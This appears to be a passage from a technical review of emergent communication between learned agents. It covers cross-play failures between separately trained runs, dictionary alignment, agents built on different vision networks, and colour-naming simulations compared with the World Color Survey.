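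Chauhan and Bera then tested all 600 ordered pairs from 25 seeds on new episodes. Agents succeeded 98.0 percent of the time with their training partners and 14.4 percent of the time with agents from other seeds. The gap was 83.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 80.7 to 86.2, calculated by resampling whole seeds.

Agents from different runs therefore did worse together than the controller that uses no messages. If their codes had differed only in which signal stood for which sector, cross-play would have scored near 0.25. The lower score suggests that the codes also differ in other ways. For instance, a vehicle that receives a new message at every step may keep changing course in response to signals it misreads.

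Next, Chauhan and Bera searched for two kinds of dictionary. One used a single relabelling throughout, and the other allowed a different relabelling in each of four contexts. They included the second kind because their theorem on optimal protocols allows labels to vary with the information both agents have. The last column of the table converts the recovered share of the gap into an approximate success rate.

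| Dictionary | Share of the gap recovered | 95 percent interval | Approximate success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 0.14 |
| Shuffled control | 0.086 | 0.039 to 0.137 | 0.22 |
| One relabelling per context | 0.147 | 0.102 to 0.196 | 0.27 |
| One relabelling throughout | 0.173 | 0.126 to 0.226 | 0.29 |

Even with the best dictionary, strangers performed only slightly better than the controller without messages. The shuffled control produced half as large a gain, and its interval overlaps those of both real alignments. Chauhan and Bera attribute part of the shuffled control's gain to how often the agents use each code. If a dictionary translates a stranger's message into a code that the vehicle often received in training, the vehicle may drive more competently even when the translation is wrong. They conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least 77 percent of the gap remains after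 the best alignment they could construct.

The decoder test gave a similar result. A decoder that predicted the sector from the code was right 53.5 percent of the time within its own run, compared with 44.5 percent for always naming the most common sector. On other runs its accuracy fell to 27.1 percent. Alignment raised that to 41.6 percent, still below the 44.5 percent baseline. Chauhan and Bera conclude that each code contains information about the sector, but that decoders from other runs cannot recover it.

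The accuracy within a run is low too. The vehicles reached the goal 98 percent of the time, but a lookup table could recover the sector from their codes only about half the time. The vehicles must have used more than the current code, such as earlier messages or their own position and heading. A test that translates one code at a time could therefore miss much of what the agents understood.

### Why the result does not refute the theorem

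If the theorem applied to the learned codes, choosing a separate relabelling for each context should have worked at least as well as using one throughout. Instead, it changed the success rate by about −0.022, with an interval from −0.043 to −0.001. With only eight seeds, the same comparison had given a difference of +0.005, which was inconclusive.

Chauhan and Bera think the poor result probably came from a shortage of data in two of the four contexts, though they have not proven this. An episode ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, so few episodes last into the later contexts. On average, the four contexts held about 1,270, 485, 9 and 2 steps at which they could compare two runs' messages. Two steps are too few to identify the right relabelling out of 24, so the extra freedom mostly fitted noise. A second way of dividing the contexts had the same problem. They conclude that their simulations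 cannot test the theorem.

It is also doubtful that this task meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a channel too narrow for the agents to earn the full reward, but the programmed sender came within 0.1 percentage points of the result with an unlimited channel. Four codes were enough for four sectors, so the limit hardly forced the agents to choose which distinctions to keep. The learned protocols were also not quite optimal, since the programmed one did slightly better.

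### Could a richer dictionary translate the codes?

To see what information the codes carried, Chauhan and Bera measured how much more accurate a lookup table from code to meaning was than always guessing the most common answer. Across the 25 seeds, the improvement averaged 17.6 percentage points for the goal's sector, 16.7 for the bearing (the direction the vehicle had to steer), 2.1 for the range (the distance to the goal) and 1.1 for the elapsed time. The codes carried no detectable information about whether the vehicle was already pointing the right way.

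These averages could arise because the agents in every run learned much the same mixture of sector and bearing, or because agents in some runs name mostly sectors and in others mostly bearings. In the second case, two codes could be closely related even though no fixed relabelling would turn one into the other.

The vehicle is at the centre and faces north, east, south or west. Suppose one observer names the goal's compass direction and another names its direction relative to the vehicle.

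| The vehicle faces | Goal north | Goal east | Goal south | Goal west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | ahead | right | behind | left |
| east | left | ahead | right | behind |
| south | behind | left | ahead | right |
| west | right | behind | left | ahead |

If all headings are equally common, "north" goes with each of the four relative directions equally often, so the best fixed relabelling is right a quarter of the time and the signals share 0 bits of information. Once the heading is known, each row pairs the signals one to one, and they share 2 bits. A relabelling that changes with the heading would therefore translate one code into the other without loss.

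This would still count as a relabelling within each context under the theorem, provided both agents know the heading. Contexts defined by elapsed time could not reveal the relabelling, because vehicles can face different ways at the same moment. The relabelling could also depend on range, if an observer used its codes for steering when the goal was far away and for something else when it was close.

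Even this kind of dictionary would fail for some codes. With the heading and distance fixed, one observer might group the remaining situations as C groups the four objects, while another groups them as F does. Swapping signals could not then translate a single message. A translator with memory might still succeed by reading the first observer's messages until it could locate the goal, then sending what the second observer would have sent.

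That success would be weak evidence of shared categories. Any code that reliably gets its own vehicle to the goal carries enough information for such a translator, so any two successful codes would count as equivalent. The more flexible the translator, the less the codes need to have in common. A useful test therefore has to limit what the dictionary may depend on, fit it on one set of episodes, check it on another, and apply the same limits to the shuffled control. Chauhan and Bera's results are good evidence that their agents' codes are not simple relabellings of one another. It remains open whether the agents divided the situations differently, or divided them alike in a way that depends on the heading.

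### A game that fixes the partition

In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) used a simpler game and found a disagreement that appears to lie almost entirely in the labels. Each of two agents has a private state with three possible values, which it sees only at the first step. At each of ten steps, both agents must act correctly on their own state and on their partner's. They can send one of six tokens or stay silent. Agents acted correctly on their partner's state 91 percent of the time with messages from their training partners, and 33 percent of the time, the chance rate, without messages.

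Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs and tested 90 combinations of a sender from one run with a receiver from another. The messages improved performance by an average of 0.001, and in 51 combinations they made it worse than silence. This agrees with the earlier calculation for randomly assigned labels. Results varied between combinations because some codes happened to match in part. Messages helped more over the whole episode when the two codes were more compatible at the first step, with a correlation of 0.71. Wu and Xiao give no p-values for the 90 combinations because each trained agent appears in several of them.

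No two runs settled on the same mapping from tokens to states. Wu and Xiao conclude from this that the task does not force a unique protocol, but it is weak evidence about anything more specific. If a sender uses a different one of the six tokens for each of the three states, it has 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible codes, and ten codes drawn at random would all differ about two times in three.

The categories could vary much less between runs, because an agent has to tell all three states apart to succeed. After two rounds of messages, a simple classifier could identify the partner's state from the receiver's internal activity with 99.9 percent accuracy. The messages in every run therefore separated the same three states. This agreement follows from the design of the game, so it is weak evidence of how agents would divide a world with more states than signals.

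### Earlier cross-play tables

*Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (Lo and colleagues, 2023) tested agents that had not trained together, using four training methods. The agents played two grid games in which they move as well as send messages. In Predator-Prey, four agents must surround moving prey, and a higher reward is better. In Find-Goal, three agents look for a location, and shorter episodes are better, with a limit of 512 steps. Each message is a list of four continuous numbers rather than discrete symbols.

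The methods differ in what shapes the messages:

- **Contrastive learning** makes an agent's messages similar to the ones it receives at around the same time, and unlike messages from other episodes.
- **Autoencoding** trains an agent to send a compressed version of what it observes.
- **Positive listening** rewards an agent for letting messages affect its actions.
- **DIAL** passes the receiver's error back through the message to the sender.

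| Strangers' training methods | Predator-Prey reward | Find-Goal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, both | −17.2 | 469 |
| Autoencoding, both | −37.9 | 480 |
| Positive listening, both | −27.1 | 492 |
| DIAL, both | −22.9 | 476 |
| Contrastive and autoencoding | −28.5 | 472 |
| Contrastive and positive listening | −24.6 | 488 |
| Contrastive and DIAL | −28.8 | 488 |
| Autoencoding and positive listening | −31.6 | 440 |
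| Autoencoding and DIAL | −29.7 | 473 |
| Positive listening and DIAL | −22.9 | 486 |

All the combinations did badly. Predator-Prey deducts 0.01 points per step and an episode lasts at most 200 steps, so a team that did nothing would lose 2 points, or 8 if the penalty applied to each of the four agents separately. Every group of agents that had not trained together lost more than that, partly because the game also deducts half a point for a failed capture.

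Changing the seed caused most of the loss in performance, and changing the method as well made little difference. In Predator-Prey, groups from one method averaged −26.2 and groups from two methods averaged −27.7. In Find-Goal, the mixed groups were slightly faster, at about 474 steps against 479. These averages give little support to Lo and colleagues' description of pairings between different methods as particularly bad.

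Of the single methods, contrastive learning gave the best result in both games when agents were paired with partners they had not trained with. Agents trained together with this method also used very similar messages. When Lo and colleagues gave members of a team the same observations, the similarity of their messages was between 0.92 and 0.98, where 1 means that two messages point in the same direction. For DIAL and positive listening, it was between 0.49 and 0.69. Yet this agreement did not carry over to teams trained with other seeds.

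The tables cannot show why agents from different teams failed together. They have no scores for these pairings without messages, so incompatible ways of moving could account for part of the drop in performance. They also don't include an attempt to align the messages, which for messages made of continuous numbers would mean rotating or stretching one team's messages to fit the other's.

### Different codes for speaking and listening

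Even a single pair may not have one shared language. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, trained pairs in which both agents could speak and listen. Each saw half of an image, and after exchanging messages both had to choose the right caption from ten. The partners did well together, but when an agent played with itself, its success fell to 10 percent, the rate for guessing. Each had developed its own way of speaking, and the other had learned to understand it. The difference disappeared in groups of three or more. *Drawing with Strangers* later reported that larger populations of sketching agents were easier for other groups to understand.

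Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, tried to remove the difference by having each agent practise with itself. In their main training, agent A always spoke and agent B always listened. Each object had a colour, a style and a shape, with ten possible values for each, and the listener had to choose among five objects. When the agents swapped roles, they succeeded 96 to 99 percent of the time with the extra practice, compared with about 20 percent without it.

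A and B succeeded without a common vocabulary. B used words for different ranges of objects than A did, so an agent could understand a word in a sense that it did not use when speaking. Someone who compared the two only as senders would conclude that they spoke different languages, although each understood the other almost perfectly. An experimenter who compares separate runs therefore needs to record which agent spoke and test both directions.

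In the same experiment, the agents' messages unexpectedly distinguished colours and styles but not shapes. With five candidates, another object of the same colour and style as the target appears in about 4 percent of rounds, so a listener that picks between the two at random guesses wrong in only about 2 percent of rounds. Marking shape would therefore have earned the agents little extra reward.

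## Agents with different architectures and perception

Agents from separate runs usually fail to understand each other even when only the random seed differs. If they also perceive the world differently, they may divide it into different categories, in which case relabelling their symbols would not help. To study this, researchers need to examine both how agents represent what they see and which symbols they send.

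In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) trained 100 pairs of agents, each with a different seed, on the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues. In one version, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two concepts, so if the sender saw a beaver, the receiver saw another beaver.

Each agent turns a photograph into a list of numbers, but the first number in one agent's list may not correspond to the first number in the other's. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore used representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each agent, they calculated how similar the lists were for every pair of photographs, then correlated the two agents' rankings of these similarities. A score of 1 means that both agents rank all the pairs in the same order.

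They also compared each agent with its input, which was the output of a pretrained vision network.

| Game and outcome | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, 96 successful pairs | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs, 4 failed pairs | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs, 19 successful pairs | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs, 81 failed pairs | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

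Successful partners came to agree almost perfectly with each other, but only weakly with the vision network. Bouchacourt and Baroni found that photographs of the same concept became less alike in the agents' representations. This counts against the harmless explanation that the agents had merely stopped distinguishing one dog from another because they never had to. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 for the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

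Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave their best pairs vectors of random numbers in place of photographs. Pairs trained on the same photographs still succeeded 95 percent of the time, and pairs trained on different photographs 87 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Noise contains no objects, so the partners must have been able to agree without recognising any. When the experimenters made the other noise vector the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 percent of cases, so the symbols marked a comparison between the two inputs.

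Success on noise does not prove that the symbols lacked conceptual content when the agents saw photographs. Suppose the sender uses a weighted sum of the input numbers to score each input on a scale from artefact to animal, then marks the one that scores higher. Two random vectors will also get different scores, and a receiver with the same scale will pick the right one. The avocados and the telephone are better evidence because they show what happened with real photographs. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) argues that the result should be unsurprising because agents can succeed by computing hash codes, short fingerprints of low-level image content.

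A pair could use many different low-level contrasts, and another pair might settle on different ones. A high RSA score between partners therefore does not imply that separately trained pairs have the same categories.

### Seven vision networks in one game

In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) built agents on seven existing vision networks. Some were convolutional networks, which detect local patterns and combine them, and others were attention-based networks, which relate patches across the image to one another.

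| Vision networks | Type | Training photographs | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, Inception, VGG 11 | convolutional | ImageNet | yes |
| ViT-B/16, Swin | attention-based | ImageNet | yes |
| ViT-S/16 (DINO) | attention-based | ImageNet | no |
| ResNet50 | convolutional | COCO | yes |

Mahaut and colleagues froze these networks and trained only small additional layers that produce and interpret messages. The receiver had to find the sender's target among 64 photographs. In the main experiments, a message was a list of 16 or 64 continuous numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices with 64-number messages.

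| Agents | New photographs of familiar categories | Unseen categories | All candidates from one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same vision network | 98.6 | 94.8 | 47.4 |
| Pairs with different vision networks | 99.2 | 82.2 | 48.6 |
| All seven networks trained together | 98.2 | 72.2 | 36.5 |
| Guessing | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

A difference in architecture hardly mattered for familiar categories but mattered more for the 52 unseen ones, which included fir trees, carpenters and organ grinders. Results for unseen categories also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44.8 percentage points for the group of seven. On photographs of celebrities' faces, pairs with the same network were right 98 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for pairs with different networks. Mahaut and colleagues suggest that agents with different networks are less likely to settle on the low-level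 features that separate very similar pictures.

Their agents did no better than chance on images of noise, unlike those of Bouchacourt and Baroni. When the receiver in one representative pair chose wrongly, it usually picked another picture from the target's category, such as a photograph of a rocket instead of a drawing of one. These results suggest that the messages carried information about objects. However, the agents might also have failed on noise because a vision network trained on photographs gives much the same output for every noise image, leaving them unable to tell the images apart.

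When agents could send only a single discrete symbol from a vocabulary of 256, accuracy fell to 78 percent for pairs with the same network, 71 percent for pairs with different networks and 62 percent for the whole group. Mahaut and colleagues noticed informally that senders in groups with discrete messages could keep different codes while the receivers learned to understand all of them. High group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the members use the same signals.

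### Joint training, newcomers and strangers

The results in the table come from joint training, in which the agents adjust to one another until they understand each other. Mahaut and colleagues also tested how fast a newcomer learns an existing protocol. They took a trained pair or group, froze its communication layers so that only the newcomer could learn, and added an agent with a vision network that the others did not have.

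With 64-number messages, every newcomer reached at least 90 percent accuracy. Four more networks, not used in the earlier experiments, exceeded 95 percent after one pass through the training photographs. With discrete messages, a newcomer needed 5 passes to reach its best accuracy, while a group starting from scratch needed 23. But one pass covers about 45,000 photographs, and the newcomer learns from its errors throughout. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can easily learn a protocol that other agents developed, but not that it would understand the protocol without training.

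Mahaut and colleagues compared the messages of senders from separately trained pairs, but did not test zero-shot understanding between separately trained pairs or groups. On average, the messages of two senders from different pairs for the same photograph were about as far apart as one sender's messages for two different photographs. A receiver from another pair that read these messages as if they came from its own partner would therefore get almost no information from them. The comparison does not show whether the codes were unrelated or whether one was a rotated version of the other.

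Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, paired agents that had not trained together. They first trained a sender that heard sounds to describe them to a receiver that saw images. They then paired this sender with a receiver that had learned to communicate about sounds with a different sender. The messages were binary strings, and the receiver could reply before choosing.

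| Further training of the new pair (epochs) | Accuracy with the new receiver | Accuracy with the original receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| 15 | 75.4% | 77.7% |
| 100 | 84.2% | 71.2% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The first score is no better than guessing, although the new receiver had been trained on messages about sounds. Pairs that differ only in their seed also fail at first contact, and Pitzer and Mihai did not include such pairs as a control, so the failure may have nothing to do with perception. After 15 epochs the sender could communicate fairly well with both receivers. Accuracy with the new receiver rose sharply after the first exchange, perhaps because that exchange helped the sender identify its partner and choose the appropriate code.

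### What the vision networks had in common

Six of the seven networks in Mahaut and colleagues' main experiments were trained on ImageNet photographs, five of them with the same human labels. The agents also played the game with ImageNet photographs. Their success could therefore reflect their similar training more than any property of the visual world.

Results from two of the networks help separate these explanations. DINO learned from ImageNet photographs without labels, and a ResNet sender paired with a DINO receiver reached 98 percent accuracy. The ResNet50 trained on COCO, a different set of photographs, was slow to learn the game even when both agents used it, which suggests that unfamiliar photographs caused more trouble than an unfamiliar partner.

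DINO and the COCO network shared neither training photographs nor labels. Combinations of the two were among the least accurate in the jointly trained group with 16-number messages, but Mahaut and colleagues describe accuracy as consistently high across all combinations. This is some evidence that shared labels are not essential. People still influenced the training of both networks, because they took and selected the photographs in both collections, often to show things that have common names.

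It is also unclear how similar the vision networks' representations were before communication training began. Mahaut and colleagues suggest that the networks had already converged, but found no significant correlation between how similar two networks' outputs were and how accurately or quickly the agents learned to communicate. The trained layers may have been flexible enough to connect networks that had little in common.

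A control experiment without trained layers supports the same conclusion. Mahaut and colleagues sorted each network's outputs into as many clusters as there were categories and used the cluster's number as the message. The receiver then picked a random candidate from the cluster with that number. Agents that used the same network were right about half the time. When they used different networks, accuracy was barely above chance, even after the researchers tried several ways to match the clusters. This simple method therefore could not recover a ready-made set of shared categories from the vision networks.

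### Agents that categorise differently

Garcia, Clouse and Butler (2022), in *Disentangling Categorization in Multi-agent Emergent Communication*, deliberately changed how agents categorise. They started from the same kind of convolutional network and made three versions:

- **The standard network** describes an image by a list of numbers without any assigned meaning.
- **The prototype network** scores an image by its resemblance to typical parts of images seen in training, such as a patch of wing. It discovers these parts itself and used 100 of them.
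- **The concept network** reserves certain numbers in its description for categories that the experimenters choose, in this case ten.

Garcia and colleagues trained every combination of sender and receiver on photographs of ten bird species, with five seeds each. Pairs with the same kind of network usually did better than mixed pairs, and mixing reduced accuracy by up to 40 percent. Receivers with the concept network did especially badly, with 48 percent accuracy when paired with a standard sender and 42 percent with a prototype sender.

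Garcia and colleagues measured how mixing affected the messages using topographic similarity, which is high when similar images get similar messages. The highest score in the bird experiment, 0.405, came from a mixed pair with a concept sender and a standard receiver. Garcia and colleagues conclude that differences between agents can make messages more orderly. This holds for some combinations but not on average, since the six mixed combinations in the bird experiment average 0.30 and the three matched ones 0.32. In a second experiment with unseen kinds of object, the averages are 0.32 and 0.34.

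Orderly messages also weren't necessarily easy to understand. In the second experiment, pairs of prototype senders and concept receivers had the highest topographic similarity, 0.450, but were right only a third of the time. Finer categories didn't always help either. Receivers with 1,000 prototypes did worse than those with 10 or 100, even though the 1,000-prototype network could classify the bird species with at least 91 percent accuracy. A larger base network reduced this disadvantage.

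In one comparison, the concept senders' internal categories were more useful than the code they had learned for expressing them. When these senders composed messages of ten symbols in the usual way, their pairs were right 53 percent of the time. When the sender instead sent a single symbol taken directly from its ten category scores, accuracy rose to 76 percent.

Topographic similarity measures how orderly a code is, but two equally orderly codes can describe different attributes of the same objects. In *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) measured which attributes the messages described. Their 64 objects combined four colours, four sizes and four shapes. They trained some vision networks to treat objects of the same colour as similar, and others to treat objects of the same size or shape as similar. They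 then froze the networks and let the agents develop three-symbol messages from a vocabulary of four symbols, with two distractors in each round.

For each attribute $a$, Ohmer and colleagues calculated

$$E(a, M) = 1 - \frac{H(a \mid M)}{H(a)},$$

where $H(a)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the message $M$, and $H(a \mid M)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A score of 1 means that the message always reveals the attribute. When both agents had the same bias, the score averaged 0.87 for the favoured attribute and 0.47 for the others. Each type of pair nevertheless succeeded in 91 to 97 percent of rounds on average. Agents that perceived colour best talked mostly about colour, and agents that perceived shape best talked mostly about shape, with nearly the same success.

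This is direct evidence that perception can change the partition as well as the labels. When Ohmer and colleagues biased only the sender or only the receiver, the sender's bias affected the messages more.

### Why similar perception does not fix the message

If agents that perceive differently can form different categories, agents that perceive similarly might form the same ones. The *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes similar perception plausible. It holds that as separately trained networks become larger and more capable, their internal geometry, meaning which items they place close together and which far apart, becomes more similar.

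Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, compared the geometry of three pretrained vision networks on the same 5,000 photographs. Two sizes of one network, DINOv2, had an RSA score of 0.42. The larger DINOv2 and MAE, a network trained by a different method, scored only 0.07. Three networks are too few to settle the hypothesis. RSA also uses all the distances at once, so a low score doesn't rule out agreement about which items are nearest neighbours.

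Even two senders that represent objects with identical geometry could still choose different messages. Suppose both place the apple, boot, candle and drum at the corners of the same oblong, with the apple near the boot and the candle near the drum. The distances may well lead a sender with two signals to group neighbours together, but they do not determine which group gets signal 1. If the oblong were a square, the distances would also not determine whether to group the apple with the boot or with the candle.

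Ochiai and colleagues compared agents that exchange messages with agents that do not. Both agents describe a photograph with five symbols from a vocabulary of 100. The listener always accepts the speaker's description if it fits the listener's view of the photograph at least as well as the listener's own description does, and sometimes accepts one that fits worse. It then trains on the description it chose. Neither agent receives a reward for being understood. In the control condition, the listener rejects all of the speaker's descriptions.

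| Vision networks of the two agents | Similarity of geometry | Similarity of messages with exchange | Similarity of messages without exchange | Shared descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical DINOv2 networks | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 78 |
| Two sizes of DINOv2 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 47 |
| DINOv2 and MAE | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 11 |

Message similarity is again an RSA score, which depends only on how much an agent's own messages differ from one another. Renaming the symbols would not change it, so different labels alone cannot explain a score of 0.04. Agents with identical vision networks gave their messages almost unrelated structures unless they could influence each other.

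The control agents had little incentive to develop an informative code, and their messages predicted far less about the photographs than the communicating agents' messages did. The control results are therefore weak evidence about separate pairs that each communicate well. Ochiai and colleagues used only three seeds, after excluding a fourth because another control condition had collapsed to a single repeated message.

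The last column counts descriptions that both agents used for at least ten of the same photographs. The DINOv2 and MAE pair shared few descriptions, which covered a broader mix of objects and followed the geometry of DINOv2 more closely than that of MAE. Agents that perceive images differently may still agree on a code, but its categories can become coarser and can fit one agent's representation of the images better than the other's.

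### Describing items by their similarity to anchors

If two networks have similar geometry but different coordinates, they can avoid the coordinates by using *relative representations*. Mahaut and colleagues trace the method to work by Moschella and colleagues in 2023, which connected parts of separately trained networks without further training. Each network describes an item by its similarities to a list of reference items, called anchors. With anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the description of item $x$ is

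$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e(x), e(a_1)), \dots, \cos(e(x), e(a_k))\big),$$

where $e(x)$ is the network's own vector for $x$ and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

Suppose the anchors are the candle and the drum. In network A, the candle is at 0 degrees, the drum at 90 and the apple at 10. Network B has the same arrangement turned by 120 degrees, so the candle is at 120, the drum at 210 and the apple at 130. The raw vectors differ, but in both networks the apple is 10 degrees from the candle and 80 from the drum, so its description is the cosines of those angles, (0.98, 0.17).

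The networks must have the same anchor items in the same order before they communicate. If network B listed the drum first, it would represent the apple as (0.17, 0.98), which network A would treat as something close to the drum.

The method also requires the two geometries to be similar. If network B placed the apple closer to the drum than to the candle, a shared list of anchors would not make the descriptions match. This could be a serious obstacle for networks as different as DINOv2 and MAE.

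A shared list of anchors could also fix the meaning of discrete messages. Independently trained agents could agree that signal 1 means "most like the first anchor" and signal 2 "most like the second". They would then use the same labels and, to the extent that their geometries agree, divide inputs into the same categories. Mahaut and colleagues mention relative representations as a possible next step for referential games but did not test them.

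## Whether category boundaries agree: colour naming

Colour is a convenient way to test whether agents that perceive the world alike also draw category boundaries in the same places. Colours shade into one another, so agents with fewer words than colours must choose where one category ends and the next begins. Researchers can compare these boundaries regardless of which words the agents use. They can also compare the agents with people, because linguists have mapped the colour categories of more than a hundred languages.

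### The World Color Survey

In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages and argued that colour naming follows universal patterns. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* describes the World Color Survey, which they later used to gather more evidence. The survey covered 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 speakers each. Every speaker named 330 coloured chips, which the interviewer presented one at a time in a fixed random order. Most of the chips form a grid of 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, and the other ten run from black through grey to white. Giving each chip the name that most speakers of a language used for it partitions the 330 chips into that language's colour categories.

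Researchers usually measure the distance between chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people. Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns*, recount how Kay and Terry Regier used it in 2003 to test whether languages agree more than chance would predict. They found the most representative colour of every term in a language, then measured how far it lay from the nearest representative colour in another language. The sum over all terms and all pairs of languages is the dispersion:

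$$D = \sum_{l,\,l^*} \; \sum_{c \in l} \; \min_{c^* \in l^*} \text{distance}(c, c^*),$$

where $l$ and $l^*$ are languages and $c$ and $c^*$ are their colour terms. Kay and Regier also made 1,000 artificial data sets by randomly rotating the real one. The artificial sets had an average dispersion 1.14 times that of the real languages, a difference that chance would produce less than 0.1 percent of the time. Human languages therefore agree about colour more than unrelated systems would, though far from completely.

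### Simulated populations with human colour discrimination

Agent-based models of colour naming go back at least to Steels and Belpaeme (2005). *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) cites their work as a forerunner. Early models showed that categories and their names can develop together within one population. Baronchelli and colleagues asked whether separate populations would develop similar categories.

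Their agents see only hue, as a number between 0 and 1, and start with a single category covering the whole range. In each game, two agents see at least two hues, and the speaker must name one hue so that the hearer can pick it out. If the speaker's category for that hue also contains another hue shown in the game, the speaker splits the category and invents new words. Small categories and synonyms multiply at first. Once the agents have settled on one word for each small category, words spread to neighbouring categories and merge them. After about 10,000 games per agent, members of a population agree on 90 to 100 percent of the naming pattern, which typically has 10 to 20 categories.

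Baronchelli and colleagues varied the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference in hue that an agent can detect. In "human" worlds it changed along the spectrum as it does in human vision, and in "neutral" worlds it was constant. Each world contained 50 populations of 50 agents, and the populations never interacted. Dispersion was about 1.14 times as high in the neutral worlds as in the human ones, the same ratio that Kay and Regier found between rotated and real languages.

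This is direct evidence that shared perception makes independent populations more alike, because the experiment changed only perception and compared populations that had not influenced one another. But human discrimination lowered dispersion by only about 12 percent. The match with the survey is also looser than the two identical ratios suggest. When Baronchelli and colleagues changed other settings, such as the population size, the ratio stayed within 10 percent of the survey's. That margin runs from about 1.03, where human discrimination makes almost no difference, to about 1.25. And because dispersion compares the centres of categories, two populations could have low dispersion while disagreeing about boundaries.

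*Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi, 2015) tested other discrimination curves. Curves with more peaks and troughs made populations more alike than the human curve did. Inverting the human curve made the fit to the survey worse, but not dramatically.

Baronchelli and colleagues also ran 5,000 populations with the human curve. Most ended with between 9 and 19 categories, so populations with identical perception differed in how many categories they had. About 1,300 ended with 14, the most common number. On average, the categories in these populations were closer to the typical pattern than randomly placed categories would be, but a few populations ended up very far from it. Relative to the average, such extreme cases were more common than in the random arrangements. They attribute these cases to early accidents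 that a population's later agreements preserve.

### Neural pairs that agree in part

Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, measured agreement between separately trained neural networks. The sender sees a chip and sends one word, and the receiver picks one of the 330 chips. A guess that lies at distance $d$ from the target in CIELAB earns

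$$r = e^{-0.001\,d^2},$$

so a perfect guess earns 1, a guess 10 units away earns 0.90 and one 50 units away earns 0.08. The sender can use up to 50 words, but noise in the colours it sees leads it to use fewer. Kågebäck and colleagues ran the experiment 25 times at each of ten noise levels, for 250 runs in all.

They then compared runs that used the same number of words. The table gives the average adjusted Rand index (1 means identical partitions).

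| Words used | Two runs | Two human languages | A run and a human language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

With six or more words, two runs usually agree on colour boundaries about as much as two human languages do. The high human scores for three and ten words are based on only four and two languages, respectively. Agents from different runs presumably wouldn't understand each other's words, but they share many of the same boundaries.

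The agents resemble one another more than they resemble people. Kågebäck and colleagues found that systems with few words lacked the human distinction between light and dark. They suspect that people need this distinction for reasons the game leaves out, such as how often particular colours come up. Agreement between runs may be low for the smallest vocabularies because these arose only under heavy noise, which could have hidden much of the colour information.

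The comparison also leaves out disagreement over the number of categories. Runs at the same noise level could end with different numbers of words, but Kågebäck and colleagues compared only runs that ended with the same number. The score of 0.59, for example, comes only from pairs of runs that both ended with seven words.

The training method made little difference to agreement. In most runs, the sender could transmit continuous numbers during training, but in a smaller set it used discrete words throughout. With seven words, agreement was 0.59 among the continuous runs, 0.55 among the discrete runs and 0.54 between the two groups. But both methods used the same CIELAB coordinates and the same reward, and these already specify which colours people find similar.

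### Measuring the efficiency of a naming system

Other studies measure how efficiently a system uses its words. They rely on the *information bottleneck*, a method for deciding which information to keep when a message cannot carry all of it. Zaslavsky and colleagues applied it to colour naming in 2018.

The account distinguishes the colour in the world, $U$, from the speaker's meaning, $M$, and the word, $W$. A speaker cannot identify a shade exactly, so the meaning is a probability distribution over colour chips, concentrated on the chip the speaker saw and those that look similar. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), an ideal listener responds to a word with the average of all the meanings the speaker could have intended by it.

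A system then has two properties, both measured in bits. Its complexity, $I(M;W)$, is how much the word reveals about the speaker's meaning. Its informativeness, $I(W;U)$, is how much the word reveals about the colour. A system is efficient if no other system of the same complexity is more informative. The most efficient systems form a curve, the optimal frontier, which researchers trace by minimising

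$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

for different values of the trade-off parameter $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to informativeness.

Suppose there are four equally common chips: red, orange, green and blue. A speaker who sees red assigns probability 0.9 to red and 0.1 to orange, and a speaker who sees orange does the reverse. Speakers confuse green and blue in the same way, but they never mistake a warm colour for a cool one.

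| Categories | Complexity | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| all four together | 0 | 0 |
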